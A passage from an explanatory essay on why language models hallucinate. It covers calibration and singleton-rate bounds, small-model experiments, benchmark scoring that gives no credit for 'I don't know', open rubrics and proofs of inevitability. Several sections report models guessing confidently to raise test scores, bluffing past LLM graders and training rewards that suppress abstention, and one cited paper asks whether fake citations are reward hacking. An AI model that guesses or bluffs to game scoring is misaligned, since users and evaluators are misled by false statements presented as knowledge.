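Pretraining rules out such models because they predict text badly. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln *p̂*(*x*) over real texts *x*, which is high when a model gives those texts a low probability. The model that recites 80 birthdays gives zero probability to true statements about the other 20 people, so its loss is infinite.

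A more general argument shows why δ tends to be small. Take every text in *T*, multiply its probability by 1 + α, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \mathcal{L}(0) + \ln\bigl(1+\alpha\,\hat{p}(T)\bigr) - p(T)\ln(1+\alpha)$$

At α = 0, the slope of this curve is *p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*), which equals δ up to sign. If a model writes these texts 90% of the time but they really occur 80% of the time, making them slightly less probable lowers the loss. Once training has reached a minimum, no such change can lower the loss, so δ must be zero.

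This assumes that the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training gets close to a minimum. Both are plausible for large models but not guaranteed. As supporting evidence, Kalai and colleagues cite a related measure of calibration in GPT-4. The base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made the match worse. They also suggest that an auditor could easily estimate δ itself by comparing training texts with the model's own output. This is easy only when one can count the possible errors, which is feasible for birthdays but not for biographies.

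A small δ means only that a model writes certain texts about as often as they occur in its training data, not that it expresses confidence honestly. A model that gave every text the same probability would also have a δ of zero. An assistant that replies "I don't know" when asked for someone's birthday may have a large δ, because people seldom write that about a birthday in its training text, but users are better off with that reply.

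A model can therefore avoid errors without contradicting the theorem if it gives up calibration in this sense, and post-training can cause it to do so. This is why Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and reject claims that no language model can avoid them.

### Birthdays that appear once

The bound matters when valid text is hard to tell from errors. Spelling follows rules that a model can learn from examples and apply to new sentences. But learning a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it predict the next person's.

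Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. In their formal version, each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the answers to other questions. Training texts may also contain "I don't know" as a response to a question, which counts as valid.

How often a model errs on arbitrary facts depends on how many of them are missing from its training data. One can't count missing facts directly, but a method devised by Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates their share from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a small corpus contains 20 birthday statements:

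| Person | Number of statements |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 9 |
| Marie Curie | 5 |
| A local mayor | 2 |
| Four people with one obituary each | 4 in total |

If we remove one of the 20 statements at random, the person it describes will be missing from the other 19 only when the statement came from one of the four obituaries. That happens 4 times in 20, so the next birthday statement from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone new.

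This 20% is the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples. Each statement in the table is one training example, so the rate is 20% even though four of the seven people (57%) appear only once.

For arbitrary facts, the error rate of any model trained on *N* examples satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

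Here sr is the singleton rate and |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. The second term accounts for the two valid answers to each question, the right date and "I don't know". The third accounts for random variation in which examples end up in the training data.

With a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third depends heavily on the amount of data:

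| Birthday examples *N* | Correction for sample size | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ | Maximum for a model that memorises and guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 points | None (the formula gives a negative number) | 33% |
| 1 million | 12 points | 8% | 21% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18% | 20% |

The common summary of the theorem, that a singleton rate of 20% means at least 20% errors, is accurate only for a well-calibrated model and a very large amount of data. With ten thousand examples, the theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum error rate.

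The supplement to the *Nature* article bases the proof on the fact that the birthdays of people missing from the training data have no influence on the model. Those dates could therefore just as well be drawn at random after training. Whatever rule the model uses to accept or reject dates, it will do no better than a coin toss on those people. If they account for 20% of birthday statements, err<sub>iiv</sub> is at least about 10%, and the factor of two in the first theorem makes the error rate at least about 20%.

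The last column of the table comes from a model that Kalai and colleagues construct to show that the bound can't be much higher. The model has a δ of zero and memorises every answer in the training data. For any other question, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response appears for the question in the training text, and otherwise picks an answer at random.

This model also shows why adding more "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough. Someone who writes "I don't know Zdan's birthday" is describing their own lack of knowledge. A language model that imitates such texts learns how often people say they don't know, which may have little to do with which dates it has learned.

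Models rarely get country capitals wrong because each capital appears many times in the training text. The singleton rate for capitals is close to zero, so the bound doesn't require any errors. The same goes for Einstein's birthday. But an obituary may be the only published source for someone's birthday, and when many people's birthdays appear only once in the text, many others don't appear at all.

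The guaranteed errors are about people who are missing from the training data. The memorising model correctly gives every birthday mentioned once, and the theorem uses the number of those birthdays only to estimate how many others are absent. A real network may fail to memorise a date after seeing it once, and it will then also make errors about the people in the obituaries.

Kalai and Vempala's original bound had the same main term, which they called the monofact rate, but it left out prompts and abstentions. It also had a much larger correction for the number of possible errors, subtracting 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods at 99% confidence. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so at a singleton rate of 20% the original bound would be negative and therefore uninformative. It is more useful for facts like Wilkins's lunch, where the false alternatives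 are almost unlimited. If half of such posts appeared only once, Kalai and Vempala would expect a calibrated model to make up about half of the posts it writes.

### How realistic the premises are

Real training text contains errors. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free text to show that hallucination has other causes too, and they expect real error rates to be higher. A model that matched flawed text perfectly would repeat its falsehoods as often as they occur, though it would make no errors if the text were clean. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives a minimum hallucination rate that errors in training text cause even with unlimited data. Post-training removes some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

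The second premise is that each fact has only one correct wording. This holds if a prompt asks for a date as DD-MM, but not for ordinary prose. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when there are several wordings, though they don't prove it. Kalai and Vempala had avoided the problem by treating all documents that express the same fact as one. The resulting form of calibration may be impossible to measure in practice, because someone would have to group all the wordings of each fact.

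Kalai and Vempala's argument depends mainly on the premise that facts follow no pattern. This is nearly true of birthdays, but many other facts are partly predictable. They mention people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, and concede that a model could learn such habits and hallucinate less. Their argument gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, where a rule determines every answer.

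The theorem also assumes that people ask about facts in the same proportions as those facts appear in the training text, which may not be true. Someone who uses a chatbot to look up neighbours and colleagues will ask about obscure people far more often than such people appear on the web, and so may see a much higher error rate than the singleton rate suggests.

Finally, the bound is useful only when there are many possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so the correction 2/|*E<sub>c</sub>*| equals 2 and the bound rules nothing out. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

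*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that the theory offers a practical way to estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate from simple counts in the training data. Developers could make these counts, but outsiders rarely have the data.

### The awkward case of invented references

Invented papers and books are among the best-known hallucinations, and the singleton rate doesn't explain them. Authors want people to know about their work, so even a paper that no one cites tends to appear on its author's CV, an institution's website and several indexes. Few references should appear only once, so the lower bound on errors about them is low.

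Kalai and Vempala recognised this from the start, and suggested that models may lack the capacity to store every title alongside everything else they have to store. Kalai and colleagues likewise attribute these errors to poor models. They illustrate the idea with trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the previous two:

- "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind".
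- "He lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "his mind".

A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it, so it can't distinguish between two prompts that both end in "out of". If the prompts are equally common and need different next words, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a modern example of an error caused by a model's limitations. For references, the claim is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database compiled from the same text would.

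This explanation is probably right but hard to test. Formally, the error rate is at least about twice the lowest misclassification rate that any setting of the network's weights could achieve. No one knows how to calculate that rate for a large model. Until someone does, "poor model" can explain any error that the singleton rate does not.

*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) offers some indirect support for the idea that a network needs many repetitions to store a fact reliably. The study asked models who wrote various papers and found that they hallucinated less as a paper's citation count rose, across models and disciplines. It used citations as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training data, after checking them against search results and an index of a large text collection. One would expect this steady decline if storing a fact takes many repetitions. The singleton bound alone does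 not explain why models should hallucinate less about a paper with 1,000 mentions than about one with ten.

Other research mostly agrees. *PhantomBench* (2026) calls it well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their pretraining data. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) provides only weak evidence against the theory. It tested whether models could supply the official codes for medical concepts, and found a correlation of only −0.04 between a concept's frequency and the share of hallucinated codes. But the study counted frequency in its own test data, not in the models' training data, and a common disease may appear in thousands of training documents that never give its code.

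*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* raises the broader objection that better calibration doesn't correct errors caused by a wrong internal model of the world. The theory of Kalai and colleagues can classify such errors as those of poor models, but it doesn't explain how the wrong internal model arises or how to fix it.

### Testing the theory on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was a true combination of actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year from the film database IMDb. Miao and Kearns trained each model on 10,000 examples, had it generate 10,000 more, and counted every combination outside the set of true facts as a hallucination.

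As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This supports the predicted direction, though the models hallucinated only about half as often as the singleton rate alone would suggest. The gap is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also increased with the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less when the rate was lower.

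The researchers also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some of the training examples. In one run with the smaller T5 model, at a singleton rate of about 28%, they trained it normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy when the model was asked for particular facts stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly under normal training.

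Repetition helped T5 only at the end of training. In GPT-2, repetition at the start reduced hallucinations by 8–10%, while repetition at the end increased them. This smaller reduction is more relevant to most current chatbots, which share GPT-2's basic design, but the models tested were tiny by current standards.

A model that has seen some facts many times may also produce fewer falsehoods just because it recites those facts more often. Miao and Kearns call this bias the most important limitation of their method. They also warn that too much repetition in training could make a model worse at learning rules, such as those of arithmetic.

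The experiments test the direction of the effect well, but not the size of the bound. Miao and Kearns say the exact relationship varied too much between models and datasets to treat the formula as an equation. The test was also not fully independent, because the journal, *PNAS*, lists Kalai and Vempala as the paper's reviewers.

### Saying anything new

Even if calibration forces a base model to hallucinate, poor calibration alone isn't enough to prevent it, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. Within Kalai and Vempala's framework, any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly hallucinate. Das and Srivastava call that probability the innovation rate.

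Suppose at most one unseen statement in 10,000 is true, and the training data don't indicate which ones are. A model that spreads its probability widely over unseen statements will mostly produce false ones, and one that concentrates on a single unseen statement will almost certainly have picked a false one. With these numbers, one can be 99% confident that at least 99% of the probability a model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones.

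One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakened as the training data grew, so it left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Kalai and Vempala ruled this out by making an extra assumption about how probable the unseen facts are, which Das and Srivastava's proof does not need.

The result is best read as evidence of how strong the framework's assumptions are. The framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out correct generalisation. Yet a model that has learned addition can correctly state a sum it has never seen. Das and Srivastava point out that the framework also has no independent notion of truth. For a model trained on samples from Wikipedia, the framework treats whatever appears in Wikipedia as fact and counts a true statement missing from Wikipedia as a hallucination.

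Das and Srivastava tried to relax the assumptions by training simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and machine judges decided whether each generated text could be a review, and the share they rejected closely tracked the innovation rate. But the judges assessed the texts' plausibility, not their truth.

Some researchers suggest that feedback on the meaning of a model's output could let it keep producing new statements while hallucinating less. Pretraining provides no such feedback, since the model never learns which of its own statements were false. Post-training can provide this feedback, but it can also reward guessing.

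*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes, but don't separate the two experimentally. It proposes to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to recall an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

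## Why tests that ignore "I don't know" reward guessing

Post-training could undo much of this. Developers can find out which of a model's statements are false and train it to say "I don't know" instead. Leading models still guess, and Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests that developers use to compare models. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing beats abstaining.
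2. Most influential tests work this way.
3. Developers choose models and training methods by their scores on these tests.
4. So the process favours models that guess.

The paper proves the claim about scoring and supports the claim about influential tests with a review. It mostly asserts the claim about developers, which is the weakest part of the argument.

### Any guess beats a blank

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a finite list of plausible answers includes at least one correct answer, a model can't consistently give every answer on the list a zero chance of being right, even if it has no idea which is correct. At least one answer therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

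Small gains from guessing add up over many questions. Say two models both know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. If the first abstains on the remaining 400 and the second guesses and gets 5% of them right, the second scores higher, 620 to 600, but also makes 380 false statements.

Even a model with perfectly accurate estimates of its chances of being right would score highest by guessing, so the proof doesn't depend on overconfidence. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better than "I don't know" whenever a search finds nothing. When another language model does the grading, it sometimes marks a long wrong answer as right, which rewards bluffing even more.

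The argument does not apply to tests that treat "I don't know" as a correct answer. In one test of social bias, a model reads about a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and has to say who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that there is no way to tell.

### Ten influential benchmarks

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards that together use ten tests. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on their own test.

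| Test | Leaderboard | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | HELM, Open LLM | A program checks whether the answer follows instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | HELM | Match with the correct answer | None |
| WildBench | HELM | A language model gives up to 10 points | Partial |
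| BBH | Open LLM | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level) | Open LLM | Match with the correct answer | None |
| MuSR | Open LLM | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Its own | Software must pass tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Its own | Multiple choice or match with the correct answer | None |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Under its scoring instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and "I don't know" probably counts as such a reply. A fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

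The review shows that binary grading is common, but few of these tests resemble the birthday question. IFEval includes tasks such as writing a long summary without commas, where abstaining would make little sense. In SWE-bench, a wrong answer is a software change that doesn't work. These tests could make a model invent birthdays only if a habit of always attempting an answer carried over from mathematics and programming to facts about people. That seems plausible, but the review doesn't test it.

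### Do the scores shape training?

Kalai and colleagues write that developers "effectively" optimise scores throughout development, including when they select data and algorithms. The paper includes no measurements of this. It points out that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the same tests. It also cites Google's announcement of Gemini 3, which used plain accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA, although the test's creators did not intend it to be used that way. But a company can publish a score without having trained for it.

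Accuracy alone doesn't decide which models get released. GPT-5-mini abstained so often that it got fewer SimpleQA questions right than the older o4-mini, but OpenAI still released it. If OpenAI had chosen by that score alone, it would have kept o4-mini, which guessed more.

There is better evidence that rewarding only right answers during training stops models from saying "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small open models with a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same question, then makes those above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

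Suppose a model answers a question four times, giving one right answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know", and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns −1, the average is −0.5. The right answer becomes more likely, even if it was a lucky guess, and "I don't know" becomes less likely, just like the errors. If abstaining earns 0 instead, the average is −0.25, and "I don't know" becomes slightly more likely. When a group contains only errors and abstentions, the first scheme gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from them, while the second still favours abstaining.

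The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B without web search, averaged over four sets of factual questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score (right minus wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | −20.9 |
| Imitating correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | −50.3 |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | −26.7 |
| Separate rewards for right, wrong and abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | +10.5 |

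A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the model in the third row, which is wrong more than three times as often as the one in the fourth. So in this experiment, the reward stopped the model from saying "I don't know", and an accuracy score favoured the result. But the experiment used small models and short questions, and it can't show how the leading companies make their decisions.

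It also suggests a simpler explanation for guessing than leaderboards. Developers may reward only right answers during training because a program can easily check them, whatever the public tests measure. In that case, reforming the leaderboards will help only if developers also change their training rewards.

*KARL* (2026) also found that rewarding only right answers suppressed abstention entirely, but that a fixed three-way reward, with separate values for right answers, abstentions and errors, could lead the model to abstain every time. Early in training, many groups of answers contain only errors and abstentions, and each of these groups pushes the model towards abstaining. Once the model always abstains, its answers all get the same reward, so it stops learning.

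*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave an expression of uncertainty the same reward as a right answer. A model could have earned the full reward by never answering, but Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of one set of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did attempt rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The researchers argue that keeping its confident right answers and hedging the rest was the easiest way to raise the reward without changing the model much.

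### Guessing without a test score

Training a model to imitate example answers can produce confident guessing even without rewards. In the second row of the table, Wei and colleagues trained Llama on correct answers. The model stopped abstaining and got fewer questions right. It probably learned to always answer because every training example gave an answer, whether or not the model's weights held the fact.

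Research by Gekhman and colleagues in 2024 supports the same conclusion. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning a model on new information can at first reduce hallucinations and later increase them. Neither result depends on how a leaderboard scores "I don't know".

Human preferences may also contribute. If people who rank answers prefer confident ones, training on their rankings will favour confidence. In the Radboud research, users rated eloquent wrong answers as highly as curt right ones, which makes such a preference plausible.

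Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, provides some indirect evidence that raters cause confident guessing. Moon compared successive training stages of four families of open models on multiple-choice questions. After preference training, the models' average confidence rose by 9.3 percentage points relative to their accuracy, which hardly changed. But Moon didn't study what the raters preferred, and the same models scored better after preference training when a question stated a penalty for errors. Preference training has also reduced some hallucinations, so the evidence against raters is weak.

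*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* treats test scoring as one of four sources of hallucination, along with flawed data, a trade-off with creativity and limits on what any program can compute or learn. This seems more reasonable than treating scoring as the main explanation, because although binary grading gives developers a reason to tolerate guessing, guessing can arise without it.

### Open rubrics

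Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. They want developers of the main benchmarks to adopt such rules instead of leaving the problem to separate hallucination tests.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers matters because no single penalty suits every use. If a test hides its penalty, a high one favors models that answer less often, while a low one favors models that guess more. If the question states the penalty, one model can score best at every penalty by adjusting how often it answers.

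Changing the main benchmarks matters because they would otherwise work against a separate test for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues contrast hallucination with a chatbot's habit of starting replies with "Certainly". One extra test can fix that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower any other score, whereas answering "I don't know" lowers nearly all of them.

They tested the proposal by asking whether a developer who cared about the score would adopt their consistency check, in which a model abstains if its two answers to a SimpleQA question disagree. Each table cell gives the average score without the check, then with it.

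| Model | No rule stated, scored by accuracy | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check raised every score when the rule was stated, including at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models scored below zero without the check. If no rule were stated, a developer would have a reason to reject the check, because it loses some right answers.

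Two details make the result less striking than it looks. First, when the rule set no penalty, the models had instructions never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column therefore don't come from abstaining. Second, much of the gain came from the penalty alone. When the researchers subtracted a point for each error without telling the models, the check still raised all four scores. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

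Stating the rule clearly improved the models' own decisions. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22.

A second experiment supports open rubrics more strongly. Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini that only right answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. o4-mini, which had already been guessing, scored 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, now had the higher accuracy.

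The same figures suggest that GPT-5-mini had been right to abstain. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by fewer than 6, so only about one in ten of the added guesses was right.

Both experiments used a single set of short factual questions. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in presenting hallucination as a problem for the whole field and not only for the companies that train the models. The researchers published their code, so others can check the results. It is harder to check whether better scores on such tests would lead to better behaviour in ordinary conversations. Users almost never state a penalty, and a model could learn to be careful only when a prompt includes one.

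### Do models follow a stated rule?

An open rubric helps only if models act on it, and the evidence on this is mixed. The four models in the main experiment abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose. But in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that ten other models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, hardly did so at all. They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered nearly every question. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

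Wang and colleagues then decided for the models whether to answer, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, this raised all ten average scores, but they all stayed below zero. GPT-5-mini's went from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. So these models had two faults that a low score alone doesn't distinguish: they didn't act on their stated confidence, and that confidence was too high.

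Moon's results suggest that even a rise in abstention can be misleading, because models may respond to being offered the option to abstain but barely respond to the threshold. Moon gave 12 versions of small open models a rule with a 75% threshold, then added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

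Training on stated thresholds didn't reliably solve this. Moon trained one model at thresholds of 50% and 90%, but when tested at 75%, it answered 1% of questions. After Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. Larger models may do better, but a test with an open rubric should report both how often a model abstains and whether its decisions change with the threshold.

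### Changes in scoring since 2025

Some scoring has changed since the 2025 preprint. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but don't quantify the differences.

The clearest change is in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience about two months after the preprint. By January 2026, accuracy and hallucination rate on the test each counted for 6.25% of the index, according to VentureBeat. In version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% and the hallucination rate 5%, so accuracy now counts for more than the hallucination rate.

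Binary grading is still common in the rest of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond in September because models had become too good at it, but five of the nine current tests, which together make up half the index's weight, are pass/fail. One of them, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, asks models to state their confidence, yet only their accuracy counts towards the index.

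Even a weight of 5% can be enough to discourage guessing. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 AA-Omniscience questions right and 350 wrong, and declines 350. If it answers one of the declined questions correctly, its index score gains 0.010 points for accuracy and loses nearly 0.004 because its hallucination rate rises slightly. A wrong answer lowers the score by about 0.007 points. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the model is more than about 53% likely to be right.

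For the best models, the formula can penalize a correct answer. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 790 of every 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong. If it correctly answered one more question that it now declines, it would gain 0.010 points for accuracy but lose about 0.014 through a higher hallucination rate, so its index would fall. The net score avoids this problem because a right answer always adds a point, and a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

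## Whether hallucination can be eliminated

Better scoring gives developers less reason to tolerate guessing, but it doesn't show how far hallucination can fall. Arguments about this often run three questions together:

- Can a model know everything?
- Can it avoid all false statements?
- Can it avoid them and still be useful?

No model can know everything. Some people's birthdays, for example, appear in no text. A model can still avoid all false statements by always replying "I don't know", but it is harder to determine how often a model must decline to answer in order to avoid errors. Much of the disagreement comes from treating proofs that no model can know everything as proofs that every model must state falsehoods.

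### A truth built to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give the best-known proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a model as a computer program that produces one output for every input, and imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct output. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

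The proof uses an argument that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models of some kind, such as all those that run within a certain time, and all possible questions. It then defines the truth by changing the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
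|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | yes | **no** |
| The truth | no | no | yes |

Model A is wrong about question 1, B about question 2 and C about question 3. The full list is infinite and includes every model at every stage of training, so every model is wrong about at least one question. A variant of the construction makes each model wrong about infinitely many questions. A model can't eliminate all its errors by checking its own work, because a model that checks its work is also a program on the list.

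The proof is valid, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. It defines the correct answers to contradict the models' answers, so it shows that every model would be wrong in some possible world, which may not be ours. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, but that doesn't show that anyone would ever ask a model about the function they construct.

They also give more realistic examples, such as listing every string of a given length made from two letters. There are 1,048,576 such strings of length 20 and more than a billion billion of length 60, so a model that has to finish in a reasonable time can't list them all. But it can truthfully say that the list is too long.

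The definition counts "I don't know" as a failure whenever the correct output is something else. But Xu and colleagues concede in their discussion that a model doesn't hallucinate if it never answers, and that it may decline any number of questions before it answers one. They also say their theorem doesn't apply to models that get information from outside their training examples, such as from a search engine or a database.

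*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* makes a similar argument from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. The paper concludes that any model must hallucinate on infinitely many such questions, but the paper allows the model only two outputs, "stops" and "doesn't stop". A system that ran each program for a million steps, answered "stops" if the program stopped and otherwise said "I don't know" would never be wrong.

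A model can also be wrong on infinitely many inputs without users often seeing errors. A model that failed only on prompts of more than a billion characters would fail on infinitely many inputs, and nobody would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this kind of reply to the computability argument.

### Avoiding errors by saying less

A different line of work asks what a model gives up if it stops making errors. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study a learner that sees random examples of valid texts and has to produce new ones. It knows only that the full set of valid texts is one of a list of candidates, which may be infinite. They want it to have two properties as the number of examples grows:

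- Consistency means that it eventually produces only valid texts.
- Breadth means that it can eventually produce every valid text it hasn't yet seen.

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had shown earlier in 2024 that consistency alone is always achievable, but their method gradually lost breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most candidate lists of interest, no learner in a large class, which includes every system that writes one token at a time, can achieve both consistency and breadth.

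A toy example shows why. Suppose the valid texts are either all the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, or all but one of them. A learner is given this fact and sees valid numbers in random order, but has no information about which number, if any, is invalid. If 7 hasn't come up, it may be invalid or it may just not have appeared yet. A learner that can output any unseen number will sometimes output the invalid one.

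A more careful learner could leave out the smallest number it hasn't seen. If only 7 is invalid, then 1 to 6 will all eventually appear, and from then on the learner leaves out only 7. If every number is valid, it makes no errors but always leaves out one valid number.

In this example, avoiding errors means leaving out only one number at a time, but that is still a failure of breadth under the theorem. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if a learner in this class must also settle on a fixed set of outputs, it can't even keep the number of missing texts finite.

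The theorem depends on the learner seeing only valid examples. If the learner also sees invalid examples labeled as such, it will eventually find out whether 7 is valid in the toy example. Kalavasis and colleagues show that consistency and breadth are then compatible for any list of candidates, and they take this as a reason to value feedback in post-training. The guarantee holds only in the long run, with unlimited examples, so it doesn't establish how much feedback a real model would need.

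A chatbot also doesn't need breadth in this sense. A model that can never produce X's birthday lacks breadth, but a user is better off with a model that says "I don't know" than with one that could give any of the 365 dates.

### A database that declines

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to claims that hallucination is inevitable. Their system uses a database to answer questions such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. The lower bound on errors that they proved for base models doesn't apply to this system, because it isn't designed to match the distribution of training text.

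When asked for X's birthday, this system answers "I don't know". Xu and colleagues would count that as a hallucination, since a correct date exists, while Kalai and colleagues would count it as a valid answer. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what "hallucination" means. By the working definition used here, Kalai and colleagues are right, because the system has stated nothing false.

But the counterexample doesn't show that a useful general assistant can avoid hallucination. The database can't draft a letter or explain a contract, and it never has to judge whether it knows an answer, because a person has already checked every entry. A chatbot has to make that judgement from an imperfect internal signal, for questions nobody anticipated. These results don't show how well it could do so.

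### Search

Search supplies facts that a model's weights lack and can greatly reduce errors, especially if the model declines to answer when the search finds nothing. Suppose a chatbot searches for 100 birthdays that it never learned. It finds a correct page for 80 of them but misreads four of those pages. The other 20 birthdays have no public record. The chatbot will make about 24 errors if it guesses those 20, but only four if it declines to answer.

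Some errors remain with search because pages can be wrong and models can misread them, as Google's overviews did with the Munich publishers. Search also does little to prevent errors such as miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

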